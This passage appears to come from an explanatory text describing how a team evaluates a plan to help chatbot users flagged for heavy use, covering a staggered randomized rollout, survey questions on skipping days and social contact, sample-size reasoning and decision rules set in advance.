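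A user who mentions suicide gets crisis help immediately, regardless of her score. The team also deletes the weekly scores after a few months because they would be harmful if misused.

To find out whether the plan works, the team starts it immediately for a random half of the flagged users and eight weeks later for the rest. Just before the second group starts, the team surveys everyone, including people who have stopped using the product. It asks whether they can skip a day when they want to, and on how many days in the past week they talked to a friend or relative about something that mattered. The team doesn't count a fall in messages as success, because some users may have moved to a rival product.

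Each group has about 950 people. If 40% reply, the team will have about 380 answers from each group, just enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who can skip a day. Since fewer than half of the flagged users had the problem, the share would have to rise by about 21 percentage points among those who did to produce that 10-point rise overall. To detect a smaller benefit, the team would have to combine flagged users from several months.

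The team decides in advance what it will do with the answers. If more people in the first group can skip a day and they have at least as much contact with others, the plan continues. If the groups don't differ, the team looks at how people answered the question about their use. If most chose never to be asked again, the team drops the question and tries something else. If people in the first group are more isolated, the team stops the plan for everyone, even if the chatbot's replies to them scored 97%.
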